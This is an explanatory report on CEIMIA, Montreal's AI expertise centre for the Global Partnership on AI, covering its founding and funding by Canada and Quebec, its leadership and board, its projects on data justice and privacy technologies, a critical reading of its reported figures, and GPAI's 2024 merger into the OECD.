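# The leadership of CEIMIA, Montreal's AI expertise centre for the Global Partnership on AI

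## Why Canada and Quebec founded the centre, and who runs it

CEIMIA, the Centre d'expertise international de Montréal en intelligence artificielle, is a non-profit organisation in Montreal that designs, finances and manages applied projects on artificial intelligence (AI). Sophie Fallaha is its executive director, and John Hepburn, former head of the Canadian research organisation Mitacs, chairs its board. The governments of Canada and Quebec announced the centre in 2019 to support the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that started work in June 2020. CEIMIA calls its field "responsible AI", meaning AI developed and used in line with ethics, human rights, inclusion and diversity, alongside innovation and economic growth. Some early English documents call the centre ICEMAI, short for International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial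 Intelligence.

CEIMIA is a small organisation, with ten people, including Fallaha, on the undated staff list on its *Team and careers* page. It is important to an intergovernmental partnership because of how GPAI's founders divided the work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, hosted the secretariat. Outside experts carried out or assessed the projects. Two national centres, one in Montreal and one in Paris, provided administrative and research support, because the experts were busy and would have had trouble finishing their work without it. CEIMIA provided that support for half of GPAI's themes.

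### What GPAI's founders set up

Canada and France jointly developed GPAI from June 2018, during their successive G7 presidencies, and first called it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and a French minister announced its mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018, and its organisational structure became public in May 2019. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a repost of a launch release, President Emmanuel Macron announced in October 2019 that GPAI would have a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal.

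GPAI launched on 15 June 2020, when fourteen countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union signed its *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The signatories undertook to support the "responsible and human-centric development and use of AI" in keeping with human rights and the democratic values in the OECD Recommendation on AI. Governments had adopted that recommendation, a non-binding standard containing the OECD AI Principles, a year earlier. It covers matters such as transparency, safety and accountability.

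Principles of this kind tell a government what to aim for and very little about how to get there. GPAI's stated purpose was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied projects. Its experts came from industry, civil society, governments and universities, and they worked in four groups. The two centres divided the groups between them:

- CEIMIA in Montreal supported the working groups on responsible AI and on data governance.
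- A centre at Inria, France's national research institute for computing, supported the working groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

The founders also asked the experts to study, in the short term, how AI could help the world respond to COVID-19. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers and founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, was to co-chair the group on responsible AI, and so would work with the centre in his own city. The centres also had to plan the annual meeting of GPAI's experts. Montreal organized the first, which was held online in December 2020.

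GPAI had 29 members and about 150 experts by 31 March 2024, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) for the year ending on that date. The original division of work lasted until July 2024, when GPAI joined with the OECD's AI work. By then, the members had also chosen a third centre, in Tokyo.

### Two governments and their reasons

Quebec committed money to an international AI organisation in Montreal before the Global Partnership on AI existed and before anyone had settled what the organisation would do. In March 2018, three months before Canada and France issued their joint statement on AI, the province announced a C$5 million grant to create such an organisation or attract one to the city. The grant went to Montréal International, the agency that promotes the region to investors and international bodies.

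Canada and Quebec founded the centre to support GPAI. On 6 September 2019, Navdeep Bains, the federal innovation minister, and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced that Montreal would host a centre of expertise for the new partnership. *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), a release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, sets out the terms. Ottawa committed up to C$10 million over five years, starting when the centre began operating. Quebec had already granted C$5 million, which brought the total to C$15 million over five years.

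The two ministers gave somewhat different reasons. Bains spoke of anticipating the problems that AI raises and easing its responsible adoption in Canada and abroad, and the release tied the project to Canada's competitive position in digital technology. Girault stressed Quebec's voice. Provinces do not ordinarily take part in international bodies in their own right, and the two governments were drafting an agreement to give Quebec a particular role within Canada's delegation to GPAI. They published it at GPAI's launch in June 2020. According to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, they modelled it on their existing arrangement for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. The GPAI agreement allowed Quebec to take part in the partnership's activities, put forward scientific perspectives and recommend experts for the working groups.

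It is unclear how much of the C$15 million was for the centre itself. In 2019 the federal department described its C$10 million as support for the centre's activities. Nine months later, *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2020) describes the same sum as support for both CEIMIA and GPAI. Both releases give the federal contribution as "up to" that amount. The C$15 million is best read as the most the two governments promised, and the centre's own share may have been lower.

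The founders also gave the centre a domestic task, which was to analyse ways of strengthening Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and to support the federal government's advisory council on AI. This is a little odd, since GPAI's commercialisation theme went to Paris, but it makes more sense in light of Quebec's original grant. In Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020), Stéphane Paquet, then head of the agency, said the centre would "do much to promote our city's expertise around the world". The city already had more than 65 international organisations, which the agency ranked as the third-largest concentration in North America, behind New York and Washington. Promotion has stayed in the centre's remit. The second of the five objectives in CEIMIA's first strategic plan, adopted in 2021, was to showcase the Quebec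 and Canadian AI sectors. That its funders also wanted it to advertise Montreal is relevant to any assessment of the centre's work for GPAI.

### From interim office to working organisation

Sources differ on when the centre began. Girault announced that it was in operation from 15 June 2020, the day GPAI launched. On 9 July, Montréal International announced the official start of the centre's activities and the appointment of Jacques Rajotte as interim executive director. Rajotte, a lawyer and senior executive, had worked for nearly 40 years, more than 15 of them in international development.

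The first board was to meet on 13 July. Apart from Rajotte, it had five members, and the founding institutions held most of the seats:

- Patrice Bachand, from Quebec's ministry of international relations
- Samuel Marleau-Ouellet, from the federal innovation department
- France Brosseau, a vice-president of Montréal International
- Lyse Langlois, executive director of OBVIA, an observatory on the social effects of AI that Quebec funds
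- Marc-Étienne Ouimette, head of public policy at Element AI, a Montreal company

Ouimette, who later became chair, gave a different starting date. In his message in the 2023–24 report, he wrote of "our beginnings in 2021" and then of a period before the "official" launch. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The centre opened in mid-2020 under an interim director and a board of founders, in time to organise the December meeting. Formal operations followed in 2021, the year of the first strategic plan and the starting point for CEIMIA's performance figures.

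### Members and board

CEIMIA is a non-profit both legally and in its accounts. Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton audited its statements for the year to 31 March 2024 under the Canadian accounting standards for non-profits and, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité*, found that they presented its finances fairly. CEIMIA's governance consists of a board of directors, the members and an advisory committee, according to its *About us* page.

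CEIMIA's members are organisations from government, business, universities and civil society, and some are international bodies. The centre had 19 members on 31 March 2024 and 18 a year later. They form a members' assembly, and the centre holds an annual general meeting. Members of a Canadian non-profit ordinarily elect its directors, so the assembly is formally above the board.

An elected board, the centre's first international one, replaced the founders' board. According to an undated notice from RAI Institute, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, three seats were for international members, three for national members and one for an international organisation. The governments of Canada and Quebec appointed the other two directors. Ouimette became chair, having moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, where he led global work on AI policy. Other members included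 Ashley Casovan, the director of RAI Institute; Marietje Schaake, a policy fellow at Stanford; and Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

The two appointed seats gave the funders formal influence over the centre, but it is unclear how they have used it. RAI Institute named nine directors without identifying the government appointees, and none of the nine held a post in either government. The same is true of the later boards. The table lists the directors named in CEIMIA's two latest annual reports and on its team page.

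| Director | 31 March 2024 | 31 March 2025 | Team page (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc-Étienne Ouimette, Amazon Web Services | Chair | – | – |
| John Hepburn, Mitacs (later its former head) | Secretary | Chair | Chair |
| Ashley Casovan, IAPP AI Governance Center | Director | Secretary | Secretary |
| Lyse Langlois, OBVIA | Treasurer | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Philippe Beaudoin, Waverly, then LoiZéro | Director | Director | Director |
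| Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention | Director | Director | Director |
| Lee Tiedrich, Duke University | Director | Director | – |
| Sonia Sennik, Creative Destruction Lab | Director | Director | – |
| Valérie Bécaert, ServiceNow Research | – | Director | – |
| Eric Pretty, ServiceNow | – | – | Director |
| Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University | – | – | Director |

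The team page is almost certainly the most recent of the three. It omits Tiedrich and Sennik, who sat on the board in both March 2024 and March 2025, and it lists Hepburn as chair, a role Hepburn took on between those dates. If the page is the most recent, the board has shrunk from eight directors to seven, while the original design had nine seats.

Hepburn was the board's secretary under Ouimette before becoming chair. He had taken over by 31 March 2025, and Ouimette had left the board by then, but CEIMIA's annual reports do not give a more precise date for the handover. Ouimette came from a technology company's policy office. Hepburn is a former chief executive and scientific director of Mitacs, which arranges research partnerships between universities and employers. Langlois is the only current director who also sat on the board in July 2020.

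### What the executive director decides

CEIMIA describes its board, members and advisory committee but does not say which decisions belong to the executive director. In that role, Fallaha heads the staff and reports each year on the centre's results to directors, members and partners, in a message that follows the chair's. According to CEIMIA's description of its mission, the staff structure projects, find money for them and manage them.

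CEIMIA distinguishes its own projects from those supporting GPAI, and Fallaha probably has more freedom with the centre's own. GPAI's experts carried out or assessed the GPAI projects, and the centre supported them. CEIMIA's own projects had no outside working group to answer to, which would leave more to the director and the board. This is an inference from the structure, and without the centre's bylaws it would be a mistake to credit or blame Fallaha personally for every choice CEIMIA has made.

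### Sophie Fallaha

Before CEIMIA, Fallaha ran CIRAIG, a Montreal research centre that brings together universities in Canada and Switzerland. It specialises in life cycle assessment, the method of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. According to her Italchamber speaker biography, *Sophie Fallaha*, she has more than 15 years' experience putting research into practice with companies, governments and non-profits, and at CIRAIG she headed a sizable team and secured two long-term research partnerships with industry.

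That career is close to CEIMIA's work, even though it includes no AI research. The centre mostly gets academics, officials and companies to finish joint projects and finds funding for them.

The date of Fallaha's appointment is uncertain. On 13 December 2021, Polytechnique Montréal announced in *Appointments to the CIRAIG management team* (2021) that Sara Russo Garrido would succeed her as CIRAIG's executive director, a post Fallaha had held for ten years. That suggests she moved to CEIMIA around the end of 2021, but neither the announcement nor her biography gives a start date. She was in the post by the time CEIMIA reported on the year to March 2024.

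Rajotte is the only head before Fallaha named in the sources, which do not show when he left or whether anyone served between them. If Fallaha arrived at the end of 2021, someone else ran CEIMIA for most of the year in which it adopted its first strategic plan, and she inherited the objectives that guided the centre through 2024.

A CEIMIA release of 26 May 2026 and the team page both list her as executive director. No source confirms whether she held the post in the last months of 2026, but none names a successor, so she is probably still there.

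## How the centre ran projects for GPAI's experts from 2021

CEIMIA could not start a GPAI project alone. Experts in the working groups proposed projects, member governments approved them, and the centre's staff found and managed the partners who did most of the work. The experts were volunteers. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), they were expected to spend about six to eight hours a month on working group meetings. CEIMIA supported two of the groups. The one on responsible AI had 64 experts in 2022, and the one on data governance had 43 members, including six observers.

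### From an idea to a contract

The data governance group's first projects, in 2021, show most clearly how an idea became a project.

1. The experts collected ideas and ranked them. According to *An update on GPAI’s Data Governance Working Group*, the group spent the spring of 2021 on this and had to leave some ideas out.
2. GPAI's Steering Committee, which had five government and six non-government members, recommended projects to the Council. The Council, a body of ministers and deputy ministers, had the final say.
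3. Two experts led each project, and others advised them.
4. The group advertised for outside partners. It published terms of reference for two projects and asked for bids by 18 June 2021. Questions went to CEIMIA's email address.
5. CEIMIA commissioned the work from the chosen partner and supported the experts while it went on.
6. The partner delivered reports or tools, often in time for GPAI's annual summit. The experts then looked for governments or funders to pay for a larger second stage.

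GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 lists the criteria for approval: projects had to be practical, fit GPAI's mandate and principles, respond to the Council's priorities, and be collaborative and able to grow. The Council also approved the completion of existing projects where there was money for it. It is hard to think of a sensible proposal that would clearly fail such broad criteria, so the experts' own ranking probably had more effect on which ideas went ahead.

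Seed money paid for the early stages of projects. In the privacy project described below, for example, the experts used it for groundwork and then looked to partner governments for a full demonstration. CEIMIA does not break down its seed money by project, but the total to March 2024 averages about C$125,000 across 28 projects. That would pay for a study or a small pilot, and anything bigger needed another funder.

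CEIMIA's staff did research as well as managing contracts. In a later stage of the work on data trusts, in which an organisation looks after data for other people, CEIMIA researchers carried out a pilot study with Teki Akuetteh, a GPAI expert. They mapped who held data on climate-related migration in the Lake Chad Basin, then designed a tool for organisations to assess how well they govern their data.

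### The 2021 strategic plan

CEIMIA's first strategic plan covered 2021 to 2025 and had five objectives:

- carry out innovative, socially responsible applied AI projects with a large impact
- showcase the Quebec and Canadian AI sectors in responsible AI
- develop new ways of collaborating on responsible AI and paying for it
- include low- and middle-income countries in the field
- promote CEIMIA's work and build its reputation at home and abroad

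Two of the five objectives are to promote Canadian AI and the centre itself. CEIMIA set indicators for each objective, many of which count activity. Those for the last objective include the number of newsletters, social media posts, webinars and conferences. The centre planned ten blog posts by March 2025 and published 24. For its projects, CEIMIA tracked seed money, matched support and total project value, but it also listed three kinds of impact: whether anyone adopted the results, what the projects added to knowledge, and whom they trained. These impacts are better measures of a project's worth but much harder to collect data on.

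### Data justice

The data justice project began with a fairly modest tender. The experts defined data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the digital data they produce. They wanted a critical review of the research, with an annotated bibliography, and preliminary guides for policymakers, for developers, and for communities that AI systems marginalise. The plan was to try out the guides in 2022.

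Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa led the project with Dewey Murdick, a member of CEIMIA's first international board, though it is unclear whether Murdick's two roles overlapped. The contract went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Data Justice in Practice*, the guide for policymakers by Leslie, Katell and colleagues, names CEIMIA as the body that commissioned the work, in collaboration with the working group. The institute had a first report, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), ready for the Paris summit that November.

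Funding from the British government then made the project much larger. The research team held more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops across five continents, according to its own account in AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*. Twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania each wrote a report on how the ideas might apply where they worked. The partners included AfroLeadership, ITS Rio and Internet Bolivia. The team also produced the guides, the literature review, a collection of case studies and a video.

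CEIMIA put the British contribution at C$3.3 million in March 2024 and C$3.6 million a year later. Both figures cover data trusts as well as data justice, and the centre gives no separate sum for either. The Turing Institute had other public money for the research. Another version of the policymakers' guide, GPAI's *Data Justice in Practice* (2025), lists two grants from British research councils and the institute's own public policy funds.

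In a second stage, the group wanted shorter documents that officials might read: a policy brief of about ten pages and two primers, one on social justice and one on economic justice. *Primer on Data and Social Justice* (Howson and Gillwald, 2025) drew heavily on the Turing Institute's research. Howson and Gillwald both worked at Research ICT Africa, and Gillwald was also one of the experts leading the project. Having Gillwald write the primer was a sensible use of expertise, but it left less distance between the people steering the work and the people producing it. GPAI's *Data Justice Policy Brief* (2025) thanks two CEIMIA employees, Arnaud Quenneville-Langis and Edward Teather, for their support.

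The project's outputs are easy to list, but it is hard to find a government that changed something because of them. The experts planned a campaign in early 2023 to discuss the recommendations with GPAI's member countries. CEIMIA promoted the project on social media, where 30 LinkedIn posts drew 8,848 views and 198 reactions. The one clear case of reuse is *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice*, but this is teaching material from The Alan Turing Institute, which did the original research.

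### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Hospitals, companies and governments often hold data that others could use but that they cannot safely share. Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods for getting useful results from such data without disclosing it. The data governance group wanted to show that these technologies could work for AI on a real problem. CEIMIA's *Well-governed data availability and access for AI* lists four planned results: a practical demonstration, guidance for data scientists and developers, guidelines for further development, and a plan to build awareness of the technology.

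The experts first chose to demonstrate two uses, pandemic resilience and sustainable transport. On 1 June 2022 CEIMIA signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency in charge of the country's digital development. Shameek Kundu, whom CEIMIA lists under IMDA, led the project with Kim McGrail of the University of British Columbia. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore was also a partner.

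The pandemic demonstration tested whether a model of how a disease spreads, which relied on sensitive data, would give the same results with data protected by the new methods. Le Peuch (2024) reported in *2023 GPAI Summit* that the results were "near-identical" at an aggregate level. Le Peuch coordinated CEIMIA's events and communications, so this is the centre's own account.

The finding is encouraging but narrow. Two models can agree on totals and still differ for small areas or groups, which may matter a great deal in an outbreak. A privacy technology must also both give accurate results and stop people from working out facts about individuals, and the comparison tests only accuracy. Le Peuch described only the pandemic case and invited organisations to suggest further uses, so the transport demonstration may not have gone ahead.

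CEIMIA values Singapore's contribution at C$1.5 million. In its fact sheet on the agreement, IMDA (2022) gave no sum and said the two sides would commit their "respective expertise", including that of Singapore's new Digital Trust Centre. That centre is at Nanyang and, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, has S$50 million of its own from Singaporean public bodies. Some of the C$1.5 million may therefore have been staff time and facilities in Singapore rather than cash for CEIMIA. IMDA called the project one of the world's first cross-border collaborations of its kind, while CEIMIA calls it the first international multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology.

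### Scaling Responsible AI Solutions

The responsible AI group ran a mentoring programme, Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, for teams that already had an AI product and wanted to expand it without harming people or the environment. Francesca Rossi and Amir Banifatemi led the first edition, in 2023. The group issued a public call, and five teams from different regions completed the programme. Each team identified its biggest obstacle to expanding responsibly, worked with experts on applying responsible AI principles at a larger scale, and wrote an implementation plan. One of the teams, ergoCub, won an award at the New Delhi summit. The group also wrote recommendations for governments based on what it had learned.

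After supporting five teams, the experts wanted to support more teams for longer in 2024 and include more participants from poorer countries. CEIMIA therefore worked with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, to extend the programme to West Africa.

The African extension began with training for the mentors, who took four modules totalling ten hours between April and June 2024. The modules covered the programme's tools, the governance of AI in Africa, how to evaluate responsible AI, and gender equity. The trainers came from CEIMIA and several other organisations, including the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the German development agency GIZ. Forty African mentors took part, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for the year to March 2025. About 20 of them were by then leading the work with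 IDRC and the African Centre for Technology Studies, and CEIMIA provided technical support under a formal agreement.

About half the mentors trained went on to run the programme themselves, which is probably the best sign of lasting capacity in the three cases. But the course was short, at ten hours, and the figure does not show whether the teams they advised went on to build fairer or more widely used products. CEIMIA reports that teams learned about ethics, data protection and data governance, but gives no measurements to support this.

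IDRC gave CEIMIA C$435,000 for projects in low- and middle-income countries, but the centre does not say how much of it went to mentoring. The global programme continued alongside the African one. Séguin (2025) reports in *In the Spotlight* that Orange Innovation Poland received a certificate at a festival in Cannes in February 2025 for its work on recognising customer satisfaction and on the personality of virtual agents.

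### GPAI's annual summits

The summits gave the experts a deadline and an audience of governments. CEIMIA organised the online meeting in Montreal in 2020, then helped the host countries with every summit up to Belgrade in December 2024. Its counts of summit sessions begin with the Tokyo summit.

| Summit | Format | Sessions CEIMIA organised |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 2020 | Online | – |
| Paris, 2021 | Online and in person | – |
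| Tokyo, 2022 | In person | 9 |
| New Delhi, 2023 | In person | 7 |
| Belgrade, 2024 | In person | More than 25 |

The Belgrade event drew over 1,200 participants, more than 100 of them GPAI experts. CEIMIA's part looks more than three times as large as in New Delhi, but some of the increase may come from how CEIMIA counted, since its Belgrade count included sessions across GPAI's working groups and priority areas.

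CEIMIA also used the summits to promote Canadian AI. It took a delegation of Canadian and Quebec organisations to Tokyo to meet Japanese counterparts. CEIMIA's annual report names 14 organisations in the delegation but elsewhere gives the number as 16.

### The money

By 31 March 2024, CEIMIA had invested more than C$3.5 million in seed money and counted more than C$7.7 million in matched support. These figures cover 28 projects, including the centre's own as well as those for GPAI. A year later, seed money had reached C$3,998,596 and matched support C$8,144,361, for a total of about C$12.1 million.

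Each dollar of seed money had therefore come with about C$2.20 of matched support by March 2024, and about C$2.04 by March 2025. Over that year, seed money grew by roughly C$0.5 million and matched support by roughly C$0.4 million, so the ratio for the year alone was around 0.9. The 2024 figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1. One poor year does not prove much, since a partner may commit money long after the first stage of a project.

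The ratio shows how much outside support the projects had for each dollar CEIMIA put in. It is a reasonable sign that other governments thought the work worth backing, but there are several reasons not to read it as a return on public money:

- CEIMIA counts volunteer time and other resources as well as cash, and someone has to put a price on them.
- Partners might have spent some of the money anyway. Britain and Singapore were both already funding institutes in these fields.
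- Some of the matched support was Canadian public money, including IDRC's C$435,000.
- The seed money does not include the centre's running costs. If Canada and Quebec paid the full C$15 million they promised in 2019, and all of it went to CEIMIA, matched support would come to about 54 cents for each of those dollars.

The support was also concentrated, with Britain and Singapore providing about four-fifths of the roughly C$8.9 million in contributions that CEIMIA listed in March 2025. Britain provided C$5.7 million, including C$2.1 million for an energy database that became the Weave platform, and Singapore provided C$1.5 million.

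The items on the list add up to about C$750,000 more than the matched support CEIMIA reported. The centre presents them all as part of the C$12.1 million, so some may count as seed money. The items on the 2024 list also exceed the reported total, adding up to C$8.6 million, though CEIMIA gave the list as the breakdown of "over" C$7.7 million.

### Outputs, partners and use

CEIMIA's other cumulative figures grew quickly between the two dates.

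| Measure since 2021 | To 31 March 2024 | To 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50, including 34 "applied" ones | 87 |
| International partnerships | 203 | 327 |
| Partnerships within Canada | 54 | 66 |
| Projects with a Canadian or Quebec partner | 56% | 78% |

The 87 outputs include 35 from the last year, and the remaining 52 are close to the earlier total of 50. CEIMIA was therefore probably counting everything it delivered, including reports, and not only applied tools. Yet Fallaha described all 35 of the latest outputs as practical tools in the director's message. A year earlier, the centre had counted only about two-thirds of its outputs as applied.

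CEIMIA defines a partnership as an organisation's contribution of money or resources to a project. For 2025 it reports 327 international partners, including 76 from low- and middle-income countries. This total probably counts an organisation once for each project it joins, so there may be fewer than 327 different organisations. In 2024, CEIMIA reported 35 partnerships with organisations in low- and middle-income countries, but elsewhere in the same report it gave the number of such organisations as 15.

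The rise in the overall share of projects with a Canadian partner, from 56% to 78%, is harder to explain. CEIMIA put the share at 86% for 2024–25 alone. For that year to raise the overall share so much, the centre would have needed almost three times as many new projects as in all the earlier years together. More likely, existing projects gained Canadian partners or CEIMIA changed how it calculated the share.

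More than 60 organisations have "tested or adopted" project results since 2021, which is the most important figure for judging whether the work was useful. CEIMIA does not say how many did each, so an agency that tried a checklist once and dropped it would count the same as one that uses it every day.

CEIMIA did name some of the organisations, reporting that three public authorities piloted a GPAI guide on how governments can share data for AI: Jigawa State in Nigeria, Turkey's Digital Transformation Office, and AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency. The project team used the lessons to improve the guide. The pilots are better evidence than the total of 60 because they show governments using the guide, but they do not show that any authority kept using it afterwards.

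GPAI has made larger claims. In its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the experts' chair, Inma Martinez, wrote that some of their work had entered "Executive Orders and AI directives". This is weak evidence about CEIMIA because Martinez did not name the orders or directives, and the claim also covers the two working groups that the Paris centre supported.

All this evidence of use comes from CEIMIA, GPAI or organisations that took part in the projects, and none of it is an independent evaluation. The centre's auditors checked its financial statements but not its adoption figures. In their report for 2022, GPAI's experts defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the United Nations' development goals, so a project could meet the definition even if nobody used its results.

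The experts seem to have recognised the problem. Their main request to governments that year was to choose projects they would like to adopt from the 2023 work plan, then join the projects' steering groups or help pay for the next stage.

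## The merger of GPAI into the OECD and the centre's changed role

GPAI reorganised in 2024 partly because the agreement on its secretariat was running out. Under a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, the OECD was to host the secretariat until December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. This account comes from the concept note that GPAI adopted as its new governing text (GPAI, 2024, GPAI(2024)5/REV2). The note does not explain why the talks failed.

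A working group that initially had 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own AI work and keep the GPAI name. On 7 March GPAI's Executive Council, which prepared decisions for ministers, chose the merger.

The merger was a quick change of direction. In December 2023, ministers had committed to strengthening GPAI's "unique and independent identity". In its New Delhi declaration the following July, GPAI (2024) recalled this pledge and announced the merger.

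### Overlap and criticism

The OECD already had a working party of government officials on AI and a network of outside experts called ONE AI. From outside, the OECD's work on AI looked much like GPAI's. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 study of what global bodies might do about the technology, puts the two in the same entry in a table of existing efforts, along with the G7 and the United Nations' telecommunications agency. GPAI's secretariat, which drafted the concept note, gave lower costs and less duplication among the reasons for merging.

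The main published criticism appeared two months after the merger, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), an essay from a Washington research institute. It makes four complaints:

- Canada and France designed GPAI so that their two centres organised all the substantive work, and other members felt little ownership of it.
- GPAI attracted members by keeping contributions small or voluntary. This left it short of reliable money, and its staff changed often.
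- Many experts expected to recommend policy, while governments wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to bodies such as the OECD.
- The confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile the OECD produced a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents.

The complaint about control is partly right about CEIMIA. The centre supported half of GPAI's themes and commissioned much of the work, but member governments approved the projects, so it is fairer to say that the centre organised the work than that it controlled it.

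The Brookings essay is less convincing on money. It says foreign governments would find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, yet Britain and Singapore together gave CEIMIA's projects about C$7.2 million in cash and other support. CEIMIA's non-profit status probably helped. But such project money does not pay for a permanent secretariat, so the complaint about GPAI's own budget stands.

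CEIMIA had counted 50 outputs by March 2024, so the disagreement is about how useful they were. Neither side has much evidence, since Brookings does not evaluate GPAI's projects and CEIMIA can point to few lasting uses.

GPAI's defenders have mostly praised it in general terms. In the Belgrade summit declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers recognised the "foundational achievements" of GPAI and the OECD. Brookings itself credits Canada and France with impressive diplomacy, since GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 at a bad time for international cooperation. The AI institute of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (IIA-LNCC), which hosted a workshop with the centres in 2026, offers a more specific defence. Its *About the Workshop* argues that the OECD's discussions excluded non-members and often involved more political bureaucracy, and that the centres' independent projects preserve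 GPAI's agility and intellectual freedom. This defends how GPAI worked but does not address the complaint about results.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) criticises the spread of GPAI, OECD and European Union frameworks without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The merger did little to change this. It brought in 16 OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI, 13 of them European and the others Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Senegal was GPAI's only African member before the merger and still is. Brookings expected the merged body to be diverse enough to escape this criticism, but that looks optimistic.

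### The governing text

The Executive Council approved the final concept note on 26 June 2024 and sent it to ministers. They had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval. The new arrangement, which the note calls an "integrated partnership", took effect on 1 July.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July. According to the Indian government release *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), members reached consensus "after extensive discussions". The deadline for comments had passed five days earlier, so the meeting probably confirmed a decision that governments had already made. The name remained somewhat unclear until December, when the Belgrade declaration confirmed that it was still GPAI.

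Three bodies govern the partnership, and the Expert Support Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo have a place in each.

| Body | Who meets, and how often | What it does | The centres' place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, usually once a year | Gives overall direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions | Take part at senior level |
| Plenary | All members, at least twice a year | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members | Observers, without a vote |
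| Steering Group | Interested governments and outside groups, about once a month | Prepares proposals but takes no decisions | One seat each |

The Plenary decides by consensus, and all members have equal rights, whether or not they belong to the OECD. In June, at one member's request, the drafters spelled out these equal rights and the members' oversight of the budget in more detail. Equal rights mattered most to the six GPAI countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), which were joining a body that would follow the OECD's rules of procedure.

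The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat. Countries that do not contribute to that budget pay an annual fee of €20,000, down from the €54,000 that members paid towards the old secretariat. Even if eight countries pay the fee, it raises only €160,000 a year, while Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million. The merger made GPAI's finances more stable by making it dependent on the OECD. The OECD budget does not cover the centres, which their own governments still fund.

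### The GPAI and GPAI-associated labels

A report needs the Plenary's approval to carry the GPAI name. The OECD secretariat drafts an outline with the experts, then takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment. The secretariat then writes the full report, which the Plenary must approve and "declassify" (clear for publication) before it appears with the GPAI and OECD logos. The Plenary works by consensus, so a single government can delay a report.

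An annex to the concept note also lets experts and centres run projects outside the official work programme, under an affiliated brand with its own logo and colours. They must tell members about these projects through the secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. The annex does not require members' approval or set out what happens if one of them objects. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

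The affiliated brand became the "GPAI-associated" label. Under the GPAI name, the OECD now coordinates policy work that all members can accept, while the centres run more exploratory projects under the associated label. *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*, from the OECD, presents this combination as a strength because the centres' practical experience can help governments reach consensus.

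Brazil's IIA-LNCC has a point about agility, since a three-week comment period is much less demanding than repeated rounds in the Steering Group and Plenary. But governments that have not approved a project have less reason to use its results. The summary of the Council's meeting of 20 February 2026 suggests that the centres have limited influence (GPAI, 2026). It lists six key projects, including a database of AI policies, a reporting system for AI developers and analysis of AI agents. None is among the centres' projects that the OECD names for 2026. The summary also records, in one sentence, that ministers welcomed an update from the three centres.

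### What CEIMIA gained and lost

On 4 June 2024 the Executive Council approved the draft text only on condition that it clarify the centres' role. The final version, which does not mark the additions, allows the centres to propose practical projects to the Plenary and lead workshops and other initiatives. They need the Plenary's approval before describing any work as GPAI's. A footnote says there were no plans for further centres, though members could consider the idea later.

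The merger weakened CEIMIA mainly by narrowing its mandate. It combined GPAI's experts, including the two working groups that CEIMIA had supported, with the OECD's network in a single community that the secretariat coordinates. Member governments nominate the community's experts, and the secretariat can invite others. CEIMIA now concentrates on associated projects that continue the work of its two former groups. It also shares its position with two other centres, whereas before it shared it only with the centre in Paris.

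In return, the centre has a formal place at every level of the partnership. Its seat on the Steering Group lets it put projects on the agenda, although it has no vote in the Plenary. It can work with more governments and a larger pool of experts than before, and can start associated projects without waiting for all those governments to agree.

CEIMIA now has less authority within GPAI but more freedom outside the official programme. Its remaining work is close to what many governments originally wanted from GPAI, which was practical tools. John Hepburn, the centre's chair, called the transition a considerable challenge that CEIMIA had met brilliantly, but gave no measure of success.

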